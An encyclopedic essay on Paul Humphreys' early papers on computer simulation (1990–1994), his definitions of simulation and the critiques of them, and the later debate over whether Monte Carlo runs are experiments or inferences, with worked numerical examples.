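# Paul Humphreys' early papers on computer simulation and numerical experimentation

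## Solving equations by computer, and why Humphreys took it up around 1990

Computer simulation uses a computer to work out how a mathematical model behaves, usually because nobody can solve the model's equations by reasoning alone. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists took it up just after the Second World War, and by the 1980s it was routine in much of physics, chemistry and engineering. Philosophers of science wrote very little about it during those decades. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022) was among the first to write about it, in a few papers that appeared between 1990 and 1995. The earliest, *Computer Simulations* (1991), was part of a 1990 conference symposium. Humphreys argued there that computational methods had become a permanent addition to science, and that existing philosophical accounts of theories misdescribed how a theory connects with its applications.

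Humphreys had more mathematical training than most philosophers. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in logic and physics from the University of Sussex, then a master's in statistics and a doctorate in philosophy (1976) from Stanford, where he also spent a term as a research associate in the sociology department. He joined the University of Virginia in 1978 and, according to the university's memorial page, *Paul Humphreys (2022)*, stayed until he retired in 2021.

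Until 1990, Humphreys wrote mainly about probability and causal explanation. Philosophers in that field still argue over "Humphreys' Paradox", which concerns the idea that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. For example, a cracked valve has some tendency to leak. Probability theory also lets us calculate the probability that the valve was cracked, given a leak. But a leak has no tendency to have cracked the valve beforehand, so Humphreys concluded in 1985 that propensities cannot be probabilities. His book on causal explanation, *The Chances of Explanation*, came out in 1989, the year he began funded work on simulation.

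### Formulas and step-by-step calculation

Suppose a quantity y shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, as the amount of a radioactive material does in suitable units, so that dy/dt = −y. If y(0) = 1, how much remains at time 1?

An analytic solution is a formula, derived mathematically, that gives the model's behaviour directly. Here the formula is y(t) = e^(−t), where e is the constant 2.718..., and it gives y(1) = 0.368 and the value of y at any other time just as easily. It also shows that y never reaches zero, which no list of values could establish.

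A numerical method calculates approximate values step by step, without the formula. At the start y is 1 and is falling at a rate of 1. The method assumes that this rate holds for a tenth of a time unit, so y drops by 0.1, to 0.9. The rate is now 0.9, so over the next tenth y drops by 0.09, to 0.81. Every step multiplies y by 0.9, and ten steps give 0.9^10 = 0.349. That is too low by about 0.019, because the calculation ignores the slowing of the decay during each step. A hundred steps of 0.01 give 0.99^100 = 0.366, which is off by about 0.002, so taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to roughly a tenth.

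The error is easy to see in this case only because the answer can be checked against the formula. Without a formula, a scientist has to judge the answer by other means, such as making the steps smaller and seeing whether the result converges. Scientists still say that the computer "solves" the equations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that this is imprecise. The computer works on a version of the equations broken into discrete steps and, if all goes well, gets an answer close to the solution of the original equations.

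Many models have no formula to check against. For a star and a planet under each other's gravity, Newton's equations yield a formula for the orbit, which is an ellipse if the planet does not escape, though finding the planet's position on a given date still takes a little numerical work. With a third body, there is generally no such convenient formula. Each body's acceleration depends on where the other two are, and their positions depend in turn on the pull of the first. The conservation laws for energy and momentum, which make the two-body problem manageable, leave too much undetermined when there are three. A few special arrangements do have simple solutions, such as three bodies at the corners of a rotating equilateral triangle. In 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published an infinite series that covers nearly every other case, but it converges too slowly to be useful for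 calculating orbits.

The procedure that gave 0.349 does work. We calculate the forces from the present positions, let everything move for a short time at the present rates, then calculate the forces again.

An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry distinguishes equations that nobody can solve analytically even in principle from those that are unsolvable only in practice. Sundman's series shows why the difference matters. A mathematician can write down a solution to a problem that is still intractable, meaning that nobody can solve it in practice with the available methods and resources.

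The people who built the first electronic computers had this problem in mind. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann observed that scientists were running expensive experiments on fluids even though they already knew the governing equations. Winkler, Chalmers and colleagues, in *A Numerical Laboratory*, quote him describing wind tunnels as "computing devices of the so-called analogy type". Engineers were using the tunnels to calculate, not to test the theory of fluids, which nobody doubted. The difficulty was worse at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, because physicists could not observe the core of a bomb closely enough by experiment, and theory quickly led to equations that nobody could solve. They turned to the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by repeated random sampling. The historian Peter Galison calls it the only solution for such problems.

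By the time Humphreys wrote, scientists were making large claims for computational methods. The National Academy of Sciences' *Science at the Frontier* (1992) quotes the astrophysicist Larry Smarr as saying that the supercomputer was "transforming the basic methods of scientific inquiry themselves". Smarr ran a supercomputing centre, which gave him good reason to think so. Whether solving equations faster changes scientific method is a philosophical question, and the answer depends on what one thought the method was before.

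### Two accounts of a theory

Philosophers of science in 1990 mostly worked with one of two accounts of what a theory is. One, the syntactic account, goes back to logical empiricists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel. On this account, a theory is a set of sentences, ideally a few axioms in a formal language, and using the theory means deducing consequences from it. In the decay example, the axiom is dy/dt = −y. Together with the sentence y(0) = 1, it implies y(1) = e^(−1). An experimenter can then measure what remains at time 1 and compare it with this value.

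Patrick Suppes at Stanford, and later Bas van Fraassen and others, thought this tied a theory too closely to its wording, since two physicists can state the same theory in different languages and from different axioms. On their semantic account, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, whatever language describes them. For radioactive decay, the family contains every curve of the form Ae^(−t), one for each starting amount A, and a scientist who applies the theory claims that the real lump behaves like one of those curves. Paul Thagard, reviewing Humphreys' later book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarized the two accounts as treating theories as "formulas" and "set-theoretical structures", and thought that neither suited psychology or neuroscience. Humphreys knew the semantic tradition well. He edited the three volumes of essays on Suppes's work, *Patrick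 Suppes: Scientific Philosopher* (1994), and the second includes his chapter "Numerical Experimentation".

Although the two accounts disagree, both leave out the work of calculation. Take Newton's laws together with the masses, positions and velocities of three bodies today. On the syntactic account, a sentence stating where the bodies will be in a thousand years either follows from these or does not, however long it would take to derive. On the semantic account, the family of structures already contains the trajectory that starts from today's positions, whether or not anyone can find it. A physicist who wants to compare the theory with telescope observations has neither the sentence nor the trajectory, so she chooses a step size and uses a computer to calculate from the equations a list of numbers that she hopes are close to the exact solution.

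A defender of either account could fairly reply that it was meant only to explain what a theory is, and that calculating results from a theory is a job for mathematicians. I think this reply would be enough if calculation only delayed answers and didn't affect which answers scientists can have.

Humphreys denied that it was. His complaint, in the summary printed in the conference volume's *Synopsis*, was about "the relation between theories and their applications". If what scientists can test depends on what they can calculate, then an account that treats every consequence of a theory as already available misdescribes testing as well as calculation.

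### The grant and the symposium

Humphreys had been working towards this complaint since the summer of 1989, when the US National Science Foundation gave him a grant for a project called "Methodological Issues in Computer Simulation". Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the award as $19,933, running from 15 June 1989 to 31 May 1991. He proposed to find out where simulation methods fit existing philosophical accounts of scientific method and where they do not.

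In the proposal, Humphreys identified three areas where he expected trouble. He wanted to examine the relation between laws and specific conditions, since a general law predicts nothing until someone supplies starting values and boundaries. He also planned to study how scientists use analogies when they build simulation models. Finally, he had noticed that these models often lack an explicit deductive structure, with no visible chain from axioms to result, and he asked how this affects our understanding of them. That last question directly challenges the syntactic account.

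He planned to begin with physics and astronomy, especially models that use Monte Carlo estimation, and then to move to "identifiability" in the social sciences. A model has an identifiability problem when the data cannot single out one set of values for its parameters. For example, if its predictions depend only on the product of two parameters, no amount of data will distinguish 2 and 3 from 1 and 6. The topic suited a philosopher who had a statistics degree and had spent some time in a sociology department. The 1990 paper instead took its main example from quantum chemistry.

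Humphreys presented that paper in a symposium on computer simulations in the physical sciences at the 1990 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association (PSA). Two other papers appear alongside his in the proceedings. Rohrlich (1991), in *Computer Simulation in the Physical Sciences*, placed simulation somewhere between theory and experiment. Ronald Laymon of Ohio State University, in *Computer Simulations, Idealizations and Approximations* (1991), asked what scientists lose and gain by handing a problem to a computer.

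Laymon described two opposite trade-offs between realism and ease of solution. In the first, scientists have a realistic description of many interacting things that no computer can handle, so they simplify each thing until the interactions can be computed, and may then adjust the output with correction factors taken from measurement. In the second, they start with an idealised model that can be solved with a formula and make it more realistic, after which the formula no longer applies and they use a computer to approximate the answer. For example, a pendulum with small swings and no air resistance has a simple formula, but there is generally none once wide swings and real drag are included.

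The second trade helps Humphreys' case more than the first. A scientist restricted to formulas often has to test a theory through a model she knows is false in some respect, and when the prediction fails, she cannot easily tell whether to blame the theory or the simplification. A computer lets her remove some of the simplifications and test the theory again, though it adds approximation errors.

The literature was still tiny some years later. When the philosopher Stephan Hartmann surveyed the uses of simulation in 1996, he cited the same three people, Humphreys, Rohrlich and Laymon, in a footnote on recent work.

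Sources differ on the dates of these papers. The symposium took place in 1990, but the proceedings carry a 1991 copyright. Humphreys' own list, on the University of Virginia's *Publications* page, dates "Computer Simulations" to 1990, while Philosophie.ch's bibliography of Humphreys gives 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia has used both years in different versions of one entry. Some authors write 1992. All these citations refer to the same ten pages, 497 to 506 of the second PSA 1990 volume. "Numerical Experimentation" is also cited as both 1993 and 1994, the year of the Suppes volumes.

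Humphreys began *Computer Simulations* (1990) by observing that philosophers had paid a great deal of attention to computers as models of human thought and as a route to intelligent artifacts. Most of the high-level computing power in science, however, went into "what appears to be a much less exciting activity: solving equations". He traced this to the machines' origins. Most early computers in Britain and the United States were built for mathematical problems that were hard or impossible to solve any other way, above all in ballistics and fluid dynamics, and a large part of American supercomputing capacity was still in weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

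The opening gives no figures for these claims, but the conference volume supports the one about philosophers. Its *Synopsis* covers 44 papers. Several, by Ronald Giere, Steve Fuller, Nancy Nersessian and others, discuss the disputed question of what the cognitive sciences can do for the philosophy of science, and Giere also considers Paul Churchland's "neurocomputational perspective" and Thagard's "computational philosophy of science". Computing had reached philosophers chiefly as a theory of the mind. Humphreys did not object to that work, and his grant proposal promised to make connections with it, but he thought it had drawn attention away from the duller and much larger use of the same machines.

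## The 1990 paper: a definition of simulation and a claim about method

Humphreys began his argument with the premise that science advances when scientists have mathematics they can solve. According to Durán (2019), in *A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations*, a survey of definitions of simulation since 1960, Humphreys meant pen-and-paper mathematics, which a mathematician can check line by line.

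Humphreys pointed out that most nonlinear ordinary differential equations, and almost all partial ones, have no known analytic solution. (An equation is nonlinear if, for example, it multiplies the unknown quantities together, and partial if they vary with position as well as time.) Even simple models can lack one. One of his examples, the Lotka–Volterra model in population biology, has just two quantities, the number of prey x and the number of predators y. With every constant set to 1, the equations are dx/dt = x − xy and dy/dt = xy − y. Prey multiply on their own and die when they meet predators, while predators starve on their own and multiply when they meet prey. No elementary formula gives x and y at a chosen time.

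Humphreys wrote that computers "turn analytically intractable problems into ones that are computationally tractable". A program can follow the two populations in short steps, as in the decay example, and a third species only adds another equation. A scientist who simplifies the equations to get a formula may lose what she wants to explain. *The World as a Process* (Hartmann 1996) gives turbulence as an example. In Hartmann's account, the physicist Lev Landau failed to explain turbulence because he left out the highest-frequency eddies.

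In the abstract, reproduced on PhilPeople's *Paul Humphreys* page, Humphreys concluded that we must represent the relation between theories and their applications differently from "the traditional logical accounts", which deal with what follows from a theory in principle and not with what scientists can get out of it in practice.

*Numerical Methods, Complexity, and Epistemic Hierarchies* (Fillion and Bangu 2015) gives an example of how much the two can differ. The determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers, and scientists often need it. Introductory courses teach a method that breaks the table into smaller and smaller tables. Another method, Gaussian elimination, first rearranges the table so that much less arithmetic is needed. Both give the same answer, so neither is logically better. For a 12-by-12 table, however, the textbook method takes about 500 million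 arithmetical operations and elimination takes about 1,700. For a 30-by-30 table, a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than eight million years for the textbook method and less than a millionth of a second for elimination.

The premises about mathematics are hard to dispute, but the conclusion also assumes that an account of theories ought to cover what people can find out from them. Humphreys made this assumption more explicit in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, where he said that philosophers of applied mathematics should stop imagining an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and stop measuring what is computable by what people can compute unaided.

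### Many electrons

To explore the properties of simulations, Humphreys took an example from quantum chemistry, which uses quantum mechanics to calculate how atoms and molecules behave. Its basic equation, Schrödinger's, dates from 1926. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac remarked that physicists now knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

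Schrödinger's equation has an analytic solution for hydrogen, which has one electron. Helium has two electrons, which repel each other with a force that depends on the distance between them. Because of the term for this repulsion, the equation does not split into a separate equation for each electron. The solution has to assign a value to every combination of electron positions, and each position takes three coordinates. If we allow only ten values for each coordinate, helium needs a table of 10^6 numbers. A water molecule, with ten electrons, needs 10^30, far more than any computer can store.

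So a computer can't solve the exact equation by brute force either. Chemists first have to find a version of the problem that it can handle. In the late 1920s the English physicist Douglas Hartree treated each electron as moving in the average field of all the others. The calculation starts with a guess at where the electrons are, which is used to compute the average field. Solving the much easier equation for each electron in that field gives a better guess, and the steps repeat until the guesses no longer change. Hartree did this before electronic computers existed. The history *Between Accuracy and Manageability* describes early quantum chemistry as theoretical work that required human labour and mathematical ingenuity as well as better machines.

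The case suits Humphreys' argument because the energy that binds a water molecule together, like the future positions of three bodies, follows from known equations, but chemists can compare it with experiment only by using an approximation. Their choice of approximation affects what they learn. Hartree's averaging leaves out how each electron's motion responds to the others from moment to moment. When such a calculation gives the wrong energy, chemists blame the averaging rather than quantum mechanics.

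### The working definition

Humphreys' working definition of a computer simulation was "any computer-implemented method for exploring the properties of mathematical models" in cases "where analytic methods are unavailable". Hartmann and Durán print "unavailable" and cite page 501, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints "not available" and cites page 500. The two wordings mean the same thing, but Hartmann's is probably accurate, since he quoted the whole sentence and thanked Humphreys for comments on a draft.

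The phrase "any computer-implemented method" covers both step-by-step calculation and the Monte Carlo method. It excludes calculation by hand, even when the steps are identical, so Hartree's original work was not a computer simulation, although the same procedure run on a computer would be. "Exploring the properties" of a model is a weaker requirement than solving it. An ecologist, for example, may only want to know whether the predators die out, or how the answer changes if they starve faster.

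The words "of mathematical models" matter because the program explores a model, and we can learn about the world from it only as far as the model represents the world. Humphreys accepted this limit. He wrote that if scientists can take the model as a realistic description and have confirmed it well, the simulation will be "as 'realistic' as any theoretical representation is". He granted that a simulation often adds approximations to those already in the model, but he called this "a difference in degree rather than in kind".

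The Lotka–Volterra equations show that such a difference can still be serious. As the populations change, the quantity x − ln x + y − ln y stays constant, so the populations repeat the same cycle. If the simple method from the decay example starts at x = 2 and y = 1, the quantity rises from 2.307 to 2.312 and then to 2.316 in the first two steps of 0.1. It keeps rising at every later step, so the calculated populations swing more and more widely. An ecologist who trusted the output would report a growing instability that the model doesn't have. Smaller steps reduce the error and better methods nearly remove it, so Humphreys can keep his claim, but only for simulations that someone has checked.

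The last clause causes the most trouble. It implies that a program stops being a simulation when a mathematician publishes a formula that solves the model, even if the program is unchanged. Analytic methods can also be available for only part of a problem. For predators and prey, they give the shape of the loop but no elementary formula for the populations at a given time. The meaning of "analytic" can also vary. Fillion and Bangu distinguish algebraic solutions, which use only arithmetic, powers and roots, from elementary ones, which also allow logarithms and trigonometric functions, and from closed-form ones, which allow further functions that mathematicians understand well. Abel and Ruffini proved that the general fifth-degree polynomial equation has no algebraic solution, but Hermite later solved it with elliptic functions, so whether analytic methods are "available" for it depends on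 which functions one admits.

Much of the definition was also old. Durán quotes Holstein and Soukup, who wrote in 1961 of equations too complex to solve without "massive electronic computers", and Teichroew and Lubin, who in 1966 called simulation "a technique of last resort". In 1968, McMillan and González likewise recommended it for systems that formal analysis could not handle. These writers were explaining when to use simulation in practice. Humphreys drew a philosophical conclusion from the same observation and showed none of their reluctance about simulation.

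### What Humphreys claimed about method

Humphreys' claim about scientific method, in the abstract's words, is that computational approaches have become "a permanent addition to the set of scientific methods". The claim covers computational approaches in general, including simulation, but leaves open what kind of method they are.

Fritz Rohrlich, a physicist at Syracuse University, went further in the companion paper. He argued that simulation provides "a qualitatively new and different methodology" that lies somewhere between theoretical physics and the empirical methods of experiment and observation. He compared its arrival with Galileo's introduction of the empirical approach and with the mathematical dynamics of Newton and Laplace. In his abstract, he called the new component "experimentation with theoretical models". The scientist varies part of a theory and watches the result, much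 as she would vary something in a laboratory.

Humphreys and Rohrlich had talked before the symposium, and Humphreys thanked him for the discussions, but Humphreys' stated claim is weaker than Rohrlich's. Someone could accept that simulation is permanent and still regard it as applied mathematics on faster equipment. Some of Humphreys' remarks suggest this view. He wrote that a simulation differs from the real thing because it simplifies and keeps only the mathematical form, but that in this respect "there is no difference between simulations and any other kind of ...". Durán, however, credits him with arguing in the same pages that computational methods can differ from the mathematical methods of numerical analysis. That separates simulation from one branch of mathematics but does not liken it to laboratory work. Humphreys took up the comparison with experiments in "Numerical Experimentation",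 and he called simulation and computational science "a distinctively new set of scientific methods" only much later, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008).

### Processes, formulas and grids

One of Hartmann's two objections to the working definition was that it doesn't mention time. He thought scientists use the word "simulation" only for dynamic models, which include assumptions about how a system changes. By his definition, a simulation "imitates one process by another process" and results from solving the equations of a dynamic model. If a computer solves them, it is a computer simulation.

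He was right that the 1990 definition is too broad. A program that estimates the area under a curve explores a mathematical model, perhaps one without an analytic solution, but few people would call it a simulation of anything. His own definition also covers odd cases, such as solving dy/dt = −y on paper. This means solving the equation of a dynamic model, so by his wording it is a simulation, though not a computer simulation.

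The philosopher R. I. G. Hughes objected in 1999 that Hartmann's version also leaves too much out, because scientists simulate things other than change over time. He was writing about the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring arrows have lower energy when they agree. A physicist may want to know how magnetised the grid is at a given temperature once it has settled. Even a 10-by-10 grid has about 10^30 possible arrangements, so she samples them with the Monte Carlo method. The program proposes flips of randomly chosen arrows, always accepting a flip that lowers the energy and only sometimes accepting one that raises it. It then averages the magnetisation over the arrangements it visits. Physicists call this a simulation, even though the order of the flips need not match anything that happens in a magnet.

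Hartmann's other objection was that simulations can be useful even when analytic methods are available. For example, he thought a scientist may learn more from watching the result on a screen than from a complicated formula. Discrete models support his point more strongly, because the computer follows the model's own steps without approximating anything. One such model is the cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that change together, in steps, according to the states of their neighbours. Rohrlich thought that cellular automata could replace differential equations in some theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against assuming that scientists use simulation only when they have equations they can't solve, since a model may be discrete from the start.

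Under one simple rule for a row of cells, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. If the row starts with a single cell on, a formula based on the odd and even numbers in Pascal's triangle gives its whole future. With a slightly different rule, there may be no known formula. A researcher would run both rules with almost the same program and would naturally say she was simulating both, but under the working definition she is simulating only the one with no known formula.

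Fillion and Bangu go deeper and question why analytic methods should come first at all. They argue that having an exact solution is not generally better for knowledge than lacking one. Suppose a model's exact solution is f(x) = x(√(x+1) − √x), and an engineer working with six significant digits needs its value at x = 500. She subtracts 22.3607 from 22.3830 and multiplies by 500, which gives 11.1500. A colleague who has written the same function as x/(√(x+1) + √x) gets 11.1748 with the same six digits, which is correct to the last digit. The engineer's formula was exact, but using it meant subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which cancelled most of her accurate digits.

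Computers now usually work with about sixteen digits rather than six, and at that precision the two expressions agree at x = 500 to about twelve digits. At x = 10^16, though, x + 1 rounds to x, so the engineer's formula gives 0 when the right answer is about 50 million. Fillion and Bangu conclude that a scientist has to study how errors grow whether or not she has a formula. They have shown this, but not that formulas are no help, since in their own example the error was removed by rewriting the formula algebraically. Their argument does raise a limited objection to Humphreys' definition. The phrase "where analytic methods are unavailable" implies that simulation is a substitute for a better method, but the analytic method isn't always better.

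### The definition of 2004

In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys replaced the working definition with a longer one that begins with a "core simulation". A concrete computing device provides a core simulation of an object or process when it produces, through a process in time, solutions to a computational model that correctly represents that object or process, "either dynamically or statically". If the model also correctly represents the structure of a real system, the device provides a core simulation of that system with respect to that object or process. A full simulation also requires a correct representation of the output.

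This definition answers most of the objections. It includes the process in time that Hartmann required, but places it in the computing, where every simulation has one. The thing simulated may be static, so the definition again covers the Ising model. Humphreys dropped the clause about unavailable analytic methods, so a program remains a simulation after someone finds a formula. A computational model in the 2004 sense need not consist of differential equations, and Durán (2017), in *Simulaciones computacionales*, lists difference equations and iterative equations among the forms that Humphreys allowed. Humphreys also now counted the display of results as part of a full simulation, which accommodates Hartmann's remark about screens. He thought that a moving picture could affect what a scientist understands in a way that a table of the same numbers might not.

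The new word "correctly" creates a difficulty that the old definition did not have. If a weather program gets a storm badly wrong, its model has not correctly represented the storm, so strictly by the new definition the program has not simulated it. Forecasters would say they simulated the storm badly. One could read Humphreys as defining only successful simulation, but he would still need to explain the unsuccessful simulations that scientists produce every day while building and correcting their models.

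### Durán's two classifications

In his 2019 survey, Durán sorts definitions of simulation into two groups. In the first, simulation is a technique for solving analytically intractable mathematical models. In the second, it is a way of describing how a target system behaves, using a simulation model that has its own methods of construction and is more than a mathematical model in code. Durán puts Humphreys' 1990 definition in the first group, alongside Hartmann's, and Humphreys' 2004 definition in the second. He admits that the later phrase about "solutions to a computational model" could bring the 2004 definition closer to the problem-solving view. Elsewhere in the survey, he says that Humphreys moved to a more intermediate position in response to criticism, which seems a more accurate description.

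Two years earlier, in 2017, Durán had presented Hartmann's and Humphreys' views as opposed. The two articles are consistent, because the 2017 article contrasts Hartmann with Humphreys' 2004 book. Durán says in a note that the 1990 paper was very close to Hartmann's ideas. His main objection to Hartmann is that nobody puts a mathematical model directly onto a computer. Programmers have to break continuous quantities into steps, and they can't always keep every property they want. For one kind of gas flow, no discrete version can both conserve energy and preserve entropy where it should. Some simulations also have no single underlying model. Durán describes an epidemic study in which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations, each assembled from several partial models. One simulation followed individual Italians, and the other followed flows of people between regions.

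By Durán's own account, Humphreys took the idea of a process in time from Hartmann's criticism and built his new definition around it. The break between Hartmann and the later Humphreys was therefore less sharp than the contrast suggests.

The problem-solving label fits the 1990 definition well but the paper as a whole less well. Durán says people in this group generally mistrust simulations and rank them below analytic methods, and that on their view simulations are no more philosophically interesting than the mathematical models they solve. But Humphreys wrote that a simulation of a well-confirmed model could be as realistic as any other theoretical representation, and he thought computing had exposed a fault in the standard accounts of how theories apply to the world.

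## Numerical Experimentation (1994): is a computer run an experiment?

Scientists who run a program many times with different inputs often call the runs "numerical experiments". Humphreys examined what kind of activity this is in a sixteen-page chapter in the second of the volumes on Patrick Suppes that he edited. Rohrlich had already placed simulation between theory and experiment at the 1990 symposium. Humphreys based his argument on the Monte Carlo method, where the comparison with experiment is most tempting because the computer draws random samples and the scientist then analyzes them statistically.

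### Estimating π with random points

A computer can estimate π by placing random points in a square with sides of length 1. A quarter circle of radius 1 centred on one corner of the square has an area of π/4, so each point lands inside it with probability π/4, or about 0.785. For each point, the computer picks two random numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1 and checks whether x² + y² is at most 1. The point (0.3, 0.8) gives 0.73 and counts as inside, while (0.9, 0.7) gives 1.30 and does not. The computer then multiplies the share of points inside by four to estimate π. If 7,900 of 10,000 points land inside, the estimate is 3.16.

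Another run would give a slightly different number. The standard error, the typical distance between a run's estimate and the true value, is 4√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is π/4 and N is the number of points. It is about 0.016 for 10,000 points and 0.0016 for a million. With 10,000 points, roughly two runs in three give an estimate between 3.125 and 3.158.

Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many points, which is inefficient for a problem this easy. Physicists accept this inefficiency in problems with many variables because a regular grid soon needs too many points, as it did for the electrons in a water molecule. The error of random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of points, regardless of the number of variables.

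Much of this would be familiar in a laboratory. The researcher collects a sample, takes more data to reduce the scatter in the results, and reports an error bar. She doesn't know beforehand what number will come out. But she is not studying a natural system. If a million points gave an answer of 2.9, she would look for a fault in the program or the random numbers rather than change her beliefs about circles.

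### Humphreys' middle ground

Humphreys placed Monte Carlo runs in a middle ground between experiments and numerical methods, which he called "numerical experimentation". Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, report that he conceded the runs were not experiments properly speaking. He also rejected the view that they are just another technique of approximation, like adding up the first terms of an infinite series and ignoring the rest.

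His reason came from random walks. A pollen grain in water zigzags as if at random, and a simple model represents it as a particle that repeatedly jumps to a randomly chosen neighbouring point on a grid. The computer follows one particle for perhaps a thousand jumps, then another, and the final positions of many particles form a distribution. In a passage that Beisbart and Norton quote from page 112, Humphreys wrote that the way of reaching this distribution is "not one of abstract inference", and that the distribution is available only by "allowing the random walks themselves to generate the distribution". He thought such models differed from ordinary mathematical ones in having a "dynamical content due to being implemented on a real computational device".

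The word "only" is too strong for simple cases. If a particle on a line jumps left or right with equal chance, then after two jumps it is at −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A computer can update this table of probabilities for a thousand jumps without drawing any random numbers. With many interacting particles, though, the table grows too large, as the grid does, and sampling walks may be the only practical way to estimate the distribution. So the claim works best as one about what scientists can do in practice, like Humphreys' 1990 claim about tractability.

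Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, read the chapter differently, taking Humphreys to argue that a computer running a program is a physical system and each run is an experimental trial on that system. The phrase about a real computational device makes this reading understandable, but the sentence it comes from is about how the distribution arises and doesn't suggest that anyone is studying the device. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, also describes Humphreys as placing simulation between experiment and theory, which seems the better reading.

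### Discovery or inference

Beisbart and Norton argue that we can learn about the world only by discovery or by inference. Discovery requires contact with the world, as when Robert Millikan suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to measure the charge of the electron. Inference transforms what we already know in a way that preserves truth or makes it highly probable. On this view, a Monte Carlo simulation is inference even when its random numbers come from a Geiger counter, because the researcher isn't trying to learn about the Geiger counter. She only needs numbers that follow a distribution she has chosen in advance, and a roulette wheel or a formula could supply them just as well.

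They tested this on π themselves, averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of x instead of counting points. Their random numbers came from a fixed rule: multiply the last number by 1,664,525, add 1,013,904,223 and keep the remainder after division by 2^32. Dividing that remainder by 2^32 gives a number between 0 and 1. If the rule starts from 0, the first of these numbers is always about 0.236. With 10,000 numbers the average was 0.785052, which makes π about 3.140. Starting from 1 gave 0.787492, or 3.150. Given enough time, a person could work out both results on paper.

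Beisbart and Norton reconstruct the argument with three premises: the 10,000 numbers are evenly distributed between 0 and 1; putting them into the formula gives 0.785052; and for a large, evenly distributed set, the formula very probably gives a value close to π/4. It follows that π/4 is very probably about 0.785.

Counting points in a square needs a stronger premise, that the pairs of numbers are evenly spread over the whole square. Suppose a faulty generator always makes y equal to x. Each coordinate is still evenly spread, but every point lies on the diagonal, the share inside the quarter circle is 1/√2, and the estimate of π is 2.83. Another million points would only bring the estimate closer to 2.83. This is what one would expect if the run is an inference, because an inference draws out the consequences of its assumptions whether or not they are true.

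The premise that the formula gives 0.785052 looks more like an observation, since the researcher reads the number off a screen and has to trust the machine. Humphreys' "real computational device" might seem to matter here. Beisbart and Norton answer that hardware can also fail when a computer adds 4,668,570,242 and 6,980,836,254, and that the possibility of failure doesn't make the addition an experiment.

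They answer his point about random walks separately. They grant that experimenters and simulators both generalise from particular cases, often with the same statistics. But each case in an experiment is an instance of the system under study, such as a real pollen grain, while a simulated walk is a surrogate that the computer derives from assumptions about pollen grains. If real grains drifted to one side for a reason nobody had thought of, watching a thousand of them could reveal the drift, but simulating a thousand walks could not.

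This defeats any version of the middle ground in which we learn more about nature from simulated walks than the program's assumptions already imply. Humphreys is not entirely clear about whether he held such a version, as Beisbart and Norton admit. They also restrict their thesis to the source of our knowledge and allow that Monte Carlo methods may be new in other ways. If Humphreys meant only that scientists now work in a new way and reach results they could not otherwise reach, his position is compatible with theirs.

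A later reply, *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that they share the pragmatics or epistemology of arguments. It classes them as "surrogate experiments", which scientists knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of object. This is close to Humphreys' position, though calling them "surrogate" concedes to Beisbart and Norton that they are not ordinary experiments.

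### Experimenting on the computer

In a 2001 paper on atmospheric modelling, Steve Norton (not John D. Norton, Beisbart's co-author) and Frederick Suppe went much further than Humphreys, calling simulation modelling "just another form of experimentation". Winsberg explains that, in their view, a valid simulation requires certain formal relations between the model, the physical system and the computer, so that the states of one map onto the states of another in a way that preserves behaviour. A scientist can then use the computer as an instrument to probe the atmosphere and obtain empirical data.

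On Norton and Suppe's view, Humphreys conceded too much when he allowed that Monte Carlo runs are not proper experiments. But their argument requires a physical system for the computer to match, and the π calculation has none. Their argument also doesn't depend on the sampling and error bars that make the calculation feel like an experiment.

Winsberg objects that they assume what a scientist most needs to establish, that the program behaves like the real system. He borrows a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone can use a painting as a mirror for a single posture only if he already knows that his posture matches the painted one.

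Beisbart asks what system the scientist is experimenting on. His conditions require an experimenter to intervene on a system and observe that same system to learn how it reacts. Someone who submits a program to a large network may not know which computer ran it. She may read the number 1.2 in the output as the surface temperature of a simulated star, but she usually could not say what it implies about any circuit, so she is not observing the hardware.

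He also imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any program in milliseconds, making the same kinds of error as a computer. Her answers would be just as useful as the computer's, yet her calculation would not be an experiment. This counts against Humphreys' remark about the real device. It counts less against his remark about random walks, since the genius would also have to follow each walk jump by jump.

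The scientist is not experimenting on the star either. She neither intervenes on it nor observes it, and Beisbart adds that her results are "over-controlled", meaning that the assumptions needed to run the simulation already imply them. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether in the 1880s, their set-up did not determine what they would find. Anyone simulating their experiment would first have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the Earth moves through the ether or that it does not, and the result would follow from that assumption.

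Beisbart extends this to Monte Carlo simulations, arguing that random fluctuations are normally too small to matter. "Imply" is a little strong here, because if a Geiger counter supplies the numbers, the assumptions behind the π calculation make it only about 95 per cent probable that 10,000 points will give an answer within 0.033 of π. Still, the remaining uncertainty comes from the sampling, and the researcher learns nothing new about her subject from it.

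### Why anyone trusts the result

Winsberg wanted to explain how simulation could be a form of theorising and still have so much in common with experiment. He concentrated on simulations that break differential equations into steps, where the resemblance cannot come from random sampling. A simulation produces a large set of numbers instead of a formula that shows at a glance how one quantity depends on another, so the scientist has to vary the inputs over many runs and look for patterns with graphs and statistics, as an experimenter would.

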